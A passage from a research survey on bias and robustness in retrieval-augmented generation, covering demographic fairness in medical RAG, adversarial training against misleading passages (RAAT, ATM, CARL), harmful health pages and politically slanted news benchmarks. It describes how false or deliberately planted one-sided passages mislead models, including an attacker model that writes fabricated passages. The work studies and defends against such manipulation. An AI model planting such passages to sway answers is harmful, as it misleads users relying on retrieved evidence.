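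These question sets test whether a system can resist misleading passages, but they don't test it on misleading questions. *FVA-RAG* (2025) deals with the asker's false belief more directly. For a question like "What are the health benefits of eating glass?", it runs extra searches for evidence against the premise.

### Questions without one right answer

Both CoRM-RAG and CF-RAG assume that the question has a correct answer, but "Should my 80-year-old father still be driving?" may not have one. If a developer set y to "no", the critic would learn to prefer passages that keep the model answering "no" whatever the daughter believes. The training would add a slant that rewording the question would do little to remove.

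CF-RAG doesn't need the answer in advance, but it gives higher scores to passages that support only the original question. Suppose the daughter asks "Why are old drivers so dangerous?" and CF-RAG generates the counterfactual question "Why are old drivers safe?" A passage that covers both the crash risk and older drivers' caution would support both questions about equally and score near zero. A passage only about crashes would score higher, so CF-RAG could make the answer more one-sided on a contested subject.

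In experiments by Leung and Urminsky, people changed their beliefs more readily when a search engine or chatbot built for the study gave broader results than they had asked for, on subjects such as caffeine and how age affects thinking. Prompting people to allow for their own narrow searches had little effect. But broader results are the wrong remedy for a plain falsehood, since someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours doesn't need the case for both sides. A system that used both broader results and a document filter would first have to decide which questions have one right answer.

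## Medical questions asked for different patients

Medical exam questions have one right answer, which usually stays the same whatever the patient's race or gender. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (Ji, Zhang and Wang, 2025) used such questions to test whether a RAG system serves all patients equally well. The researchers asked each question about several patients and tried four ways of making the answers more equal. In one test, a vote over the system's answers for the different patients nearly halved the largest accuracy gap between groups, from 0.13 to 0.07. But the system got fewer questions right than random guessing would, so these gaps may have little to do with medical judgment.

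### One question, up to twelve patients

Ji and colleagues add a race (Caucasian, African American, Asian or Hispanic) and a gender (male, female or non-binary) to the patient in a medical question, such as "Which medication is recommended for a patient with chest pain?" The combinations make 12 versions of the question, though some experiments used only four to six. Because only the question changes, this avoids the invented facts that word-swapping can put into documents.

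The questions came from three multiple-choice collections (MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU) and one open-ended collection, EquityMedQA. For each version of a question, the system searched PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks and Wikipedia, usually retrieved 15 passages, and gave them to one of four language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

To see whether the search results depended on the patient, Ji and colleagues measured the overlap between the sets of passages, A and B, that two versions retrieved:

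overlap = number of passages in both A and B / number in A or B

If two versions of a question each retrieve 15 passages and share 12, the overlap is 12/18, or 67%. The reported overlaps ranged from 61% to 76%, so changing the patient replaced roughly two to four of the 15 passages.

For MMLU questions with no remedy applied, the overlap was 68% with PMC-LLaMA-13B and 76% with Llama 3 8B. This difference is odd because the language model receives the passages only after the search, so it shouldn't affect which ones the search finds. The runs may have used different questions or search settings.

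A lower overlap didn't mean a larger accuracy gap, either. When Ji and colleagues replaced BM25's keyword matching with the embedder Contriever, the overlap fell from 71% to 64% and the gap narrowed from 0.11 to 0.07.

### Four remedies at answer time

- **Step-by-step reasoning.** The prompt tells the model to reason in steps and to separate the medical facts from the description of the patient.
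- **Counterfactual checking.** The model also receives the question with other demographic labels, and the system checks its answers for inconsistencies.
- **Adversarial prompting.** The system rewords the question to rely less on terms for race and gender.
- **Majority vote.** The model answers each version separately, and the system returns the most common answer. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers and picks the largest group.

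All four remedies act when the system answers a question, and none trains a model. The "adversarial" remedy is only a prompt. It has no opposing classifier, unlike AdvBert, and doesn't train the model on misleading passages.

### Parity and opportunity gaps

Ji and colleagues compare groups with two standard measures of fairness:

demographic parity gap = largest difference between any two groups in P(correct answer)

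equal opportunity gap = the same difference, counting only answerable questions

Demographic parity usually compares how often groups receive a favourable decision, such as a loan, whether or not the decision is right. Here the favourable outcome is a correct answer, so the parity gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest.

The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model. Each cell in the gap columns shows the parity gap and then the opportunity gap.

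| Remedy | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA gaps | EquityMedQA ROUGE-L | EquityMedQA gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 0.13, 0.11 | 43.0% | 0.15, 0.12 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.5% | 0.10, 0.09 | 44.2% | 0.11, 0.10 |
| Counterfactual checking | 21.3% | 0.09, 0.08 | 45.1% | 0.09, 0.08 |
| Adversarial prompting | 21.0% | 0.11, 0.09 | 44.8% | 0.10, 0.09 |
| Majority vote | 22.9% | 0.07, 0.06 | 48.0% | 0.08, 0.07 |

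ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. Computing a gap from it requires a cut-off for what counts as correct, but Ji and colleagues don't give one.

The two kinds of gap should also be identical for MedMCQA, because every exam question has an answer. Ji and colleagues suggest that the answerable questions may be unevenly spread across groups, but that can't happen if every group gets copies of the same questions.

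### Accuracy below chance

Random guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy. On MedMCQA, DeepSeek-R1-8B scored below that even with the vote, and Llama 3 8B scored 7.9% without the vote.

Other researchers got much higher scores from similar systems. PMC-LLaMA-13B scored 14.3% on MedMCQA in this study but 48.3% in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), which used the same kinds of corpora and retrievers. In *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), four medical models with 8 billion parameters scored about 50% to 66%.

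A model that knew no medicine would score about 25% by guessing. The most likely explanation for a lower score is that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in much of the output and counted those cases as wrong. If so, the gap of 0.13 might show only that the model gave answers the program could read more often for some patients than for others.

This problem did occur in a more careful study, *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026), which asked models to choose opioid doses. Without retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B gave no readable dose in 25% of its answers to one set of questions. Retrieval removed nearly all of these failures, and Roy and colleagues note that this may explain part of the apparent improvement in consistency between patients.

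Chance could also produce gaps of this size. The parity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracies, so it will rarely be zero even if the model is equally accurate for every group. With 200 questions per group, 12 equally accurate groups would show an average gap of about 0.09 if their errors were independent. Using the same questions for every group would reduce that figure. Ji and colleagues report neither the number of questions nor a margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether the fall from 0.13 to 0.07 is due to chance.

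### The vote should leave no gap

Suppose six versions of a question produce the answers A, A, B, A, C and A. The vote returns A for all six patients. Whether A is right or wrong, accuracy is the same for every group, so the gap must be zero.

Ji and colleagues don't explain the 0.07 gap they report. Perhaps the vote pooled the genders within each race, which would remove gaps between genders but leave those between races. Or they may have scored the groups on different questions, in which case part of the gap reflects differences in how hard the questions were.

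Even a gap of zero wouldn't show that the vote had helped anyone. If B was the right answer in the example, the vote changed the only correct answer to a wrong one.

The vote raised accuracy by 4.2 points, but varying the patient may have contributed nothing to that gain. Taking the most common of several answers often helps because it evens out random errors, and Ji and colleagues compared the vote with a single version of each question. A fairer comparison would be with a vote over repeated answers to the same version.

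A study without retrieval suggests that such a vote can also narrow the differences between groups. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences between groups. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers to the same prompt, produced four, and step-by-step reasoning produced none. In Parihar and Cheng's experiments, however, step-by-step reasoning made retrieval increase the bias score, so the radiology result may not carry over to RAG.

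### Does retrieval make the answer depend on the patient?

*Retrieval Shift as a Source of Demographic Bias in Medical RAG* compares three medical RAG systems with two language models used alone, on MedQA questions with altered patient descriptions. The RAG systems were substantially more sensitive to the alterations. Adding demographic details often replaced clinically relevant documents with ones that matched the patient's group but not the medical problem. For example, a question about a Hispanic woman's chest pain might bring up a paper on diabetes in Hispanic women.

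This happened even without a strong demographic imbalance in the corpus, so the study attributes it to how the retriever represents the text. Filtering the results with a classifier helped only partly. The study calls for representations that don't change with the patient's group. Adversarial removal and linear erasure aim to produce such representations, but nobody seems to have tested either on a medical retriever.

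*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* reports the opposite result. It tested GPT-4o mini with retrieval from textbooks and a medical reference work, using 300 pairs of questions that differed in the patient's gender and 300 that differed in ethnicity. Retrieval raised accuracy from about 70% to the low-to-mid 70s without creating new disparities.

Both results can be right, because accuracy can be equal for men and women even when many answers change with the patient's gender. For example, on a set of 100 questions, a system might answer questions 1 to 70 correctly for women and questions 31 to 100 correctly for men. Its accuracy would be 70% for both, but changing the patient's gender would change whether it was right on 60 questions. The second study could also have missed a modest gap, because with 300 questions per group and accuracy near 70%, a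 standard test detects only differences of about 7 points or more.

One simple remedy is to leave the patient's identity out of the search. Roy and colleagues did this with 77 guidelines on pain management around surgery. Their search used the case and its risk factors but not the patient's name, race or gender, so it returned the same ten passages for all eight versions of a case. The table shows how often all eight patients then got the same dose decision. The four options included giving no dose.

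| Model | Without retrieval | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 69.0% |

The same passages made three models more consistent and the fourth much less so. With the guidelines, some inconsistencies remained, but none of the models showed a significant difference between groups. The order of the passages also affected accuracy. GPT-5.4 correctly decided whether to prescribe at all in 99% of cases when the passages were in random order and 86% when they were in reverse order. A patient's race could therefore affect an answer just by changing the order of the search results.

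Unequal retrieval doesn't always lead to unequal accuracy. In *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2026) studied real hospital patients instead of counterfactual ones. Llama 3.1 8B had to identify each patient's main procedure from the discharge notes, using similar past cases. Retrieving five cases raised accuracy from 80% to 92%, and the gaps between groups were about one point. But the retrieved cases didn't reflect the groups' shares of the corpus, especially for gender. Choosing cases more randomly made the shares more equal, but the most random setting eliminated the gain in accuracy.

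### How often the answer changes anyway

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, argue that auditors have to measure this variation before calling a difference bias. They cite a study by Purkayastha and colleagues in which adding demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to MedQA questions. They also cite Bellibatlu and colleagues, who reran identical prompts for clinical decisions and found that six models' decisions changed 2.5% to 23.7% of the time. Random variation could therefore account for much of the 20.3%.

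Besides changing the patient's gender, *EQUITRIAGE* includes a control that replaces the name with another from the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If the new name changes the model's answer as often as a new gender does, the model is probably reacting to any change in the text.

Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models without retrieval, comparing the responses for each patient with those for a white man, using the same case and random seed. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Differences in rated pain were less than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and one of the two experiments couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient, since the white man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of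 responses, depending on the model.

No medical RAG study seems to have combined these controls with a search that includes the patient's identity. Such a study could show how much of the sensitivity in *Retrieval Shift* comes from the search and how much from noise.

### When the answer should change

All these tests rely on counterfactual fairness, which *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* defines as giving the same output for a case whatever the person's demographic attributes. That standard is wrong for some medical questions. For example, the US drug regulator recommends a starting dose of 5 mg of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women, but 5 or 10 mg for men, because women clear the drug more slowly and may be less fit to drive the next morning.

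Race is harder to judge. British guidelines on high blood pressure have recommended a different first drug for many Black patients, but some doctors argue that race should play no part in the choice.

A small but not negligible share of medical questions should be answered differently for different patients. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, graders judged that the answers to 91% of counterfactual pairs should not differ, which leaves 9%. Some researchers remove these cases in advance. *DiversityMedQA* (2024) checks that each change of patient leaves the clinical answer the same, and *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) uses only questions whose answers don't depend on demographics. Ji and colleagues don't describe such a filter.

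Their discussion of errors also conflicts with their measures. When the system chose a lung drug for a Hispanic woman with chest pain, they criticised it for ignoring risk factors specific to women or Hispanic patients. But a system that considered those factors would retrieve different passages for her than for a white man, which would lower its overlap score. *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care* recommends retrieving evidence specific to a patient's sex or ethnic group to reduce bias. A low overlap score can therefore result from either irrelevant passages or better ones, and someone has to read them to tell which.

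Asking the model to consider equity may not solve this. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026), researchers added a one-sentence request like this to medical questions that gave no demographic details. All 47 models sometimes invented details, such as the patient's race or access to care, and these sometimes changed the recommended answer.

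The vote is riskiest when a group needs a different answer. Suppose a system recommends 10 mg of zolpidem for the male and non-binary versions of a question and, correctly, 5 mg for the female version. The vote would give the woman 10 mg, and the parity measure would show no gap if it compared recommendations instead of correctness. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that voting may hide clinically relevant differences and suggest adaptive methods that would account for them.

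## Training the answering model against misleading passages

None of the four medical remedies involved training a model, and CoRM-RAG, which Liu and colleagues built for questions that contain false beliefs, involved training only a ranker. Adversarial training on inputs can also train the language model that writes the answer to stop following misleading passages.

Three systems trained this way answered more factual questions correctly. But the bad passages in their training were false or irrelevant, and a slanted passage can be true. Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of training makes answers less slanted.

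### Training on the worst of four versions

The simplest opponent picks from a fixed menu. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, prepared four versions of each training question. Every version comes with a passage that contains the right answer, and three versions add a bad one:

- a passage on the same subject that lacks the answer
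- an irrelevant passage, retrieved for some other question
- a "counterfactual" passage, which is a copy of a good passage with a wrong answer in place of the right one.

Their method, RAAT, computes a loss for each version. T is the number of words in the right answer:

L = −(1/T) × sum of log P(next word of the right answer)

It then trains on the version with the largest loss:

L_ada = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²

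The squared term penalises large differences between the versions, so that the model doesn't get good at handling one kind of bad passage while staying poor at another. A small classifier attached to the model learns to recognise which of the four versions the model has been given. The total loss, including the classifier's loss L_cls, is 2 × L_ada + L_cls.

The answer to "What character did Natalie Portman play in Star Wars?" is Padmé Amidala. The model's loss might be 0.3 with the good passage alone, 0.4 with an added passage about volcanoes, 0.9 with an added biography of Portman that doesn't name the role, and 1.2 with an added copy of the good passage that names Princess Leia instead. L_ada is then 1.2 + 0.1 × (1.2 − 0.3)², or 1.28. If L_cls is 0.5, the total is 3.06, and training adjusts the model to lower it. After a few rounds, the Leia copy may raise the loss less than the biography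 does, and RAAT will then switch to training on the biography.

Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000 others. The table shows how often its answers exactly matched the reference.

| Training | Good passage only | With a counterfactual passage added | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 38.4% | 13.4 |
| Good passages only | 74.0% | 65.4% | 8.6 |
| All four versions of every question | 80.2% | 79.2% | 0.9 |
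| RAAT | 83.1% | 82.1% | 1.0 |

Training on all four versions, without an adversary choosing among them, already removed nearly all the damage. Choosing the worst version raised accuracy by a further 2.9 points whether or not a false passage was present, so it seems to have made the model better at these questions in general rather than harder to mislead.

The test was also fairly easy, because it always included a good passage that contradicted the false one, and its false passages were made in the same way as those used in training.

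### An opponent that writes its own passages

*ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the menu with a second language model, the attacker, which writes false passages for each question and gets better at this over successive rounds of training. The attacker also shuffles the passages, because language models tend to rely more on passages in some positions in a list than in others.

The attacker's reward is the perplexity of the right answer when the answering model has read only the false passage:

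perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(next word of the right answer))

One round on the Portman question goes like this:

1. The attacker writes several false passages. In the first round of the actual experiment, one gave Portman a secret role as a Sith Lord called Mara Jade-Solo, and another had her playing the young Princess Leia.
2. The answering model computes the probability of the right answer after each passage. Suppose it is 0.2 after the Sith Lord passage and 0.5 after the Leia passage. Treating the answer as a single word, the perplexities are 5 and 2, so the Sith Lord passage wins.
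3. The attacker trains on the passages with the highest and lowest perplexity, as a winner and a loser.
4. The answering model trains on the retrieved passages and the false ones mixed together.

The attacker's loss in step 3 is:

−log σ(β log(A(winner)/A₀(winner)) − β log(A(loser)/A₀(loser)))

A is the attacker's probability of writing a passage, and A₀ is that probability before any training. The function σ is the one in CoRM-RAG's confidence loss, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the attacker becomes more likely to write passages like the winner and less likely to write ones like the loser.

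In step 4, D is the original list of passages and D′ is the list with the false ones added. The answering model's loss is:

−sum of log P(next word of the right answer, given D′) + α × sum of KL(P given D, P given D′)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the false passages have moved the model's probabilities. Suppose they lower the probability of "Padmé Amidala" from 0.9 to 0.4, and the remaining probability in each case goes to the same wrong answer. The loss's first term is then 0.92 and the divergence is 0.55. With α at 0.2, the value Zhu and colleagues normally used, the loss is 1.03.

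Tests of the method used Llama 2 7B, with lists of five retrieved passages and five false ones written by a model other than the attacker. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly right answers rose from 46.3% before the adversarial rounds to 49.5% after one round and 54.2% after two, then fell to 53.7%. The best gains on two other collections were only about two points. On PopQA, which was not used in training, accuracy rose from 34.1% to 42.1% after one round but fell to 37.6% after the next.

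Most of the improvement came from the divergence term. With α at 0, three rounds raised the Natural Questions score only to 48.1%, while α at 0.5 lowered it to 41.7%, below where it started. Training the model to keep its answer when new passages arrived therefore helped, but only up to a point. Keeping the answer is useful when the new passages are fabricated, but it may be the wrong behavior when they are true.

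### A retriever that competes and cooperates

The newest of the three systems, CARL (co-opetition adversarial learning), makes the retriever the answering model's opponent. "Co-opetition" is a business term for rivals who also cooperate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented CARL in *Compete to Complete* at ACL, a large language-processing conference, in July. The retriever is DPR, an embedder that searches Wikipedia, and the answering model is Qwen2-7B, a language model that answers from three retrieved passages.

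For each question q, the language model sees one relevant passage d among a set of distractors, D⁻, and gives each passage a probability of being the relevant one. The two players train on the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over the retriever, max over the language model: average of log P(d | q, d and D⁻)

The language model and the retriever are trained with opposing goals. The language model learns to pick out the relevant passage, and the retriever learns to find distractors that the language model confuses with it. The language model's own generated answers are also added to the pool as distractors.

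On its own, this contest would train the retriever to find misleading passages, which is the last thing a user needs. CARL therefore adds a cooperative loss:

−sum over passages of P_model(passage) × log P_retriever(passage)

This is smallest when the retriever gives each passage the same probability as the language model does.

Liu, Liu and colleagues include the question "In which sitcom did Penelope Wilton play the wife of Richard Briers?" The answer is *Ever Decreasing Circles*, but Briers also starred in *The Good Life*. A training round might go as follows:

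1. The language model gives a probability of 0.5 to a passage on *Ever Decreasing Circles*, 0.4 to one on *The Good Life* and 0.1 to a third. The contested quantity is log 0.5, or −0.69. The retriever's own probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the cooperative loss is 1.04.
2. The retriever updates. Matching the language model's probabilities would lower the cooperative loss to 0.94, while the contest pushes the retriever towards more confusing distractors.
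3. The system recomputes the vectors for all of Wikipedia, because the retriever has changed. This takes about 80% of the training time.
4. The retriever supplies new distractors and the language model updates. If its probability for the right passage rises to 0.8, the contested quantity rises to −0.22.

The paper doesn't make fully clear what the system does in step 4. The objective requires distractors that are hard to tell from the relevant passage, but in the training loop as described, the language model trains on the passages *least* relevant to the question, which should be easy to reject. The objective also rewards choosing the right passage rather than writing the right answer, and the paper doesn't give a formula that combines the two.

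### Was it resistance that improved?

CARL was tested on seven datasets: three for question answering, one for fact checking, two for filling in a missing fact about a person or thing, and one for conversation. It had the best score on four of them, and the best average among the systems with results on all seven. The scores below are percentages, and the average combines slightly different measures.

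| System | Natural Questions | Fact-checking | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 44.2 | 73.3 | 57.6 |
| RAAT | 46.3 | 80.1 | 62.0 |
| CARL with a frozen retriever | 45.1 | 70.0 | 59.3 |
| CARL without the cooperative loss | 46.3 | 81.6 | 62.6 |
| CARL | 47.6 | 84.9 | 64.7 |

With the retriever frozen, CARL beat standard RAG by only 1.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the full system, and it did worse than standard RAG at fact-checking. Most of the gain therefore depended on training the retriever. This could be because a trained retriever supplies harder distractors during training, or just because it finds better passages when someone asks a question. The trained retriever did find better passages on Natural Questions, where the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages rose from 79.4% to 82.5%.

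CARL's scores depended surprisingly little on the size of the language model. On four of the collections, CARL averaged 60.8 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 and 57.7 with the half-billion-parameter version, while standard RAG averaged 54.0 with the larger model. This also suggests that much of the improvement came from the passages.

The language model became better at handling bad passages, but it also improved on Natural Questions with no passages, from 22.1% to 33.9%. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning. A more mundane explanation is that the model had trained on questions of the same type and had learned to give the short answers that exact matching requires.

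No experiment added misleading passages at test time, so the results show how accurate CARL is on ordinary search results but not how well it resists falsehood. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of competition from that of cooperation. When they varied the number of training rounds on four collections, scores on three of them fell slightly after peaking.

### When helpful and harmful pages arrive together

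*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, September 2025) measured how much misleading passages hurt a model that has not been trained to resist them. It used health questions of the form "Can this treatment help with that condition?", 22 about Covid and 27 about other conditions, such as whether Dupixent can treat eczema. Human assessors had already marked web pages as helpful or harmful, depending mainly on whether the pages agreed with the medical consensus. A second language model judged whether each answer took the correct side.

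The table gives GPT-4.1's share of right answers to neutrally worded questions.

| Page supplied | General health | Covid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| One helpful page | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| One harmful page | 37.7% | 70.3% |

The other five models showed much the same pattern. GPT-5, for example, fell from 81.6% to 43.4% on general health when it received a harmful page. Amirshahi and colleagues guess that the drop on Covid was smaller because developers took extra care over a subject with so much public misinformation.

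A further test paired a helpful page with a misleading one. Some of the misleading pages were false texts that earlier researchers had generated with language models. Given only a page of the most damaging kind, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of the general health questions correctly. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% if the helpful page came before the false one and 45.0% if it came after. The model still did far better with no pages at all, answering 92.5% correctly, although these questions were worded to hint at the right answer.

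The proportions mattered more than the order. With eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly. With eight of the most damaging false passages and two helpful ones, it answered only 4.3% correctly, even with the hint. The majority always came first in these lists, but order had made little difference in the pairs, so the proportions are probably the main reason for the gap.

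The question's wording affected accuracy. When given a harmful page on general health, GPT-4.1 answered correctly 50.9% of the time if the question leaned towards the truth and 32.6% of the time if it leaned away, as in "My doctor told me that..." followed by a false claim.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The error margins appear to treat each page as a separate test, although 175 harmful pages shared the same 27 questions. Even so, the fall from 89% to 38% is too large to be due to chance.

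RAAT's test of adversarial training was easy because a good passage was always present. "Helpful" here means "agrees with the right answer", which is hard to apply to bias because a question like the one about the elderly father's driving may not have a right answer.

### True passages leave nothing to detect

CARL got the sitcom question wrong, answering *The Good Life* after reading a passage about that programme. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe the passage as factually incorrect, but the part they print correctly places Briers and Felicity Kendal in *The Good Life*. The passage misled the model because it was about the right actor in the wrong series. Exact-match scoring at least detects the mistake here, because the question has one answer.

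The score doesn't reveal slant. Suppose someone applied RAAT to the driving question and retrieved five accurate reports of crashes. Its classifier distinguishes between no bad passage, an irrelevant passage, one that lacks the answer and one that contradicts it. The model has no reason to discount an accurate crash report, and neither RAAT's classifier nor its answer loss checks for what the five reports leave out. *Compete to Complete* has the same limitation, since its language model learns to tell relevant passages from distractors, and all five reports are relevant. More generally, *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* points out that standard RAG training doesn't penalise an unbalanced selection of facts.

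ATM's divergence term could even preserve a slant. Suppose the original list holds the five crash reports, and the new list adds a passage about people who became isolated after giving up their cars. A fair answer should change, but a model trained to keep its answer when new passages arrive might not change it. ATM's training added only fabricated passages, so the model may still respond to true ones, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

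One-sided but true passages sway models that have had no special training. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added factually correct documents from one side of the argument to a collection on 210 controversial questions. They scored each answer 1 for supporting the proposition, −1 for opposing it and 0 for neutrality, then averaged the scores. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the material on a topic, all four models tested shifted towards the side those documents supported. The shift grew steadily with the share of added documents. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) likewise found that one-sided arguments moved models' answers to divisive yes-or-no questions, however the researchers presented the arguments. In *Bias Amplification in RAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that people can also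 plant biased passages deliberately, and that defences against explicit misinformation do little against credible-looking text.

Yang and colleagues argue that a defence based on judging truth or falsehood doesn't apply here, and they changed the mix of passages instead. A small classifier labels each retrieved document as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system then passes on two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, with an instruction to avoid bias. This moved the average stance 0.11 to 0.35 closer to zero, depending on the direction of the slant and the share of added documents. In the test across four models, small leanings of 0.05 to 0.06 remained when the added documents were supportive.

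Asking for varied passages wouldn't have the same effect as balancing them by stance, since two documents can make different arguments for the same side. But balancing by stance requires documents from both sides, and it gives them equal space even when the evidence favors one.

I found no tests that measure the stance of answers from RAAT, ATM or CARL, or which groups of people those answers represent.

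Such a test would be easy to run by giving the trained and untrained versions of a model the same one-sided documents, but the result is hard to predict. Training a model to discount misleading documents might reduce the influence of all its documents, which would lower the sensitivity, s, in the equation from Kim and colleagues. Less of the documents' slant would then reach the answer, but an embedder biased in the opposite direction from the model would also correct less of the model's own bias.

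A developer could use the same training to reduce slant directly. RAAT's four versions of a question might become four sets of passages: one balanced, two drawn entirely from opposite sides, and one with a majority from one side. All four would be paired with the same balanced answer. Training on the largest loss would then focus on the set that moved the model furthest from that answer. But somebody would have to write the balanced answers, and people would disagree about them. When all the passages came from one side, the model would also have to supply the other side from memory, although retrieval is meant to replace reliance on memory.

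## Tests on politically slanted news

PoliFrameQA, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests whether political slants cancel out when a RAG system retrieves articles from several sides. For each question, the model receives a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Every model tested repeated slanted facts from the articles, and none of four remedies clearly filtered them out without also losing neutral facts.

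A separate method from May 2026 trains a model to treat left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. It made a small model much more consistent, but the model's answers came from its training, not from retrieved articles.

### How PoliFrameQA finds slanted facts

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, the paper behind PoliFrameQA, takes its definition of informational bias from BASIL, an earlier collection of annotated news articles. Informational bias is tangential, speculative or background information that sways readers' opinions of the people or organisations in the story. For example, a report on a bill to retest drivers over 80 might mention that the bill's sponsor once lost his own licence. Even if true, this detail adds no information about the bill and makes the sponsor look like a hypocrite.

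The articles come from AllSides, a website that groups coverage of the same event by the outlets' political leanings. GPT-4o mini wrote one question for each group of three articles, and the researchers kept the question only if each article alone was enough to answer it. This left 1,907 questions from 3,066 groups. One question was how Dan Bishop's association with President Trump influenced his victory in a North Carolina election, with NBC News as the left-leaning source and Fox News the right-leaning one.

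The facts come from model-written answers, not directly from the articles. GPT-4o mini answered each question three times, using one article each time, and Gemma 3 27B split these reference answers into single statements. An automatic matcher then separated facts that appeared in more than one side's answer from those specific to one side, and a detector classified the side-specific facts as neutral or biased. This produced about 71,400 facts: 47,000 shared, 19,200 neutral but specific to one side, and 5,200 biased, which is fewer than three biased facts per question.

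### Coverage, bias ratio and selective bias

The model under test receives all three articles and writes one answer, which Gemma splits into facts in the same way. The researchers then calculate three measures, counting the shared facts as neutral:

coverage = neutral facts repeated in the answer / all neutral facts in the reference answers

bias ratio = biased facts repeated in the answer / all facts in the answer

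selective bias of one side = that side's biased facts repeated in the answer / all of that side's biased facts

Suppose the articles on retesting drivers yield 20 neutral facts and four biased ones (two from the left, one from the centre and one from the right). The model's answer contains 20 facts. Ten match neutral facts, one matches a biased fact from the left, one matches the biased fact from the right, and eight match nothing. Coverage is 10/20, or 0.5, and the bias ratio is 2/20, or 0.1. Selective bias is 0.5 for the left, 0 for the centre and 1 for the right.

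A model could get a bias ratio of 0 by writing only that politicians are debating a bill. Such an answer would have low coverage, because it would repeat hardly any of the neutral facts.

### What the models repeated

In the main test, GPT-4o mini had the highest coverage, 0.587, and the highest bias ratio, 0.113. It also generated the reference answers, so the researchers leave it out of their rankings. Llama 2 7B had the lowest coverage, 0.476, and the lowest bias ratio, 0.076. Three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fell in between.

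Selective bias ranged from 0.49 to 0.68, so the answers repeated roughly half to two thirds of each side's biased facts. Coverage ranged from 0.48 to 0.59, meaning the answers repeated neutral facts at a similar rate. The models didn't filter out slanted facts, though they don't seem to have favored them either.

The researchers also describe "selective amplification", because all four ranked models repeated more of the right's biased facts than of the centre's. The evidence for this is weak, since the differences were only 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points and each model's margin of error included zero. When the researchers generated new answers to 100 questions, the difference reversed in some runs for two of the three models. Each side has only about 0.9 biased facts per question, so one match can move a question's score from 0 to 1.

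*Polistemics* (2026) also found small differences between parties when models answered from good political evidence, with scores for the German parties ranging from 94% to 99%. The differences grew when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory, and the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring party averaged 4.7 points for the GPT model and 11.9 for Qwen. These differences came mostly from models misjudging how certain the evidence was or departing from it, and partiality contributed little. Developers who want a model to treat parties equally may therefore gain more from filling gaps in the corpus than from training the model to be impartial.

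Newer and larger models did no better on PoliFrameQA. The table gives results on 500 of the questions.

| Model | Year | Coverage | Bias ratio | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 0.447 | 0.079 | 125 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 0.359 | 0.118 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 0.379 | 0.120 | 75 |
| Qwen2 7B | 2024 | 0.540 | 0.100 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 0.387 | 0.115 | 73 |
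| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 0.373 | 0.090 | 97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 0.378 | 0.100 | 85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 0.350 | 0.100 | 93 |

In each family, the larger model repeated more of every side's biased facts than the smaller one, by 3 to 13 points, though most of these increases are close to the margin of error. The newer Qwen models paraphrase more, which the researchers think lowered their coverage because the matcher detected fewer facts. If so, the matcher probably missed some biased facts too, and these models' bias ratios may be too low.

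The largest model had 72 billion parameters and the newest came out in 2025, so the leading models of late 2026 could behave differently.

### Four remedies that mostly said less

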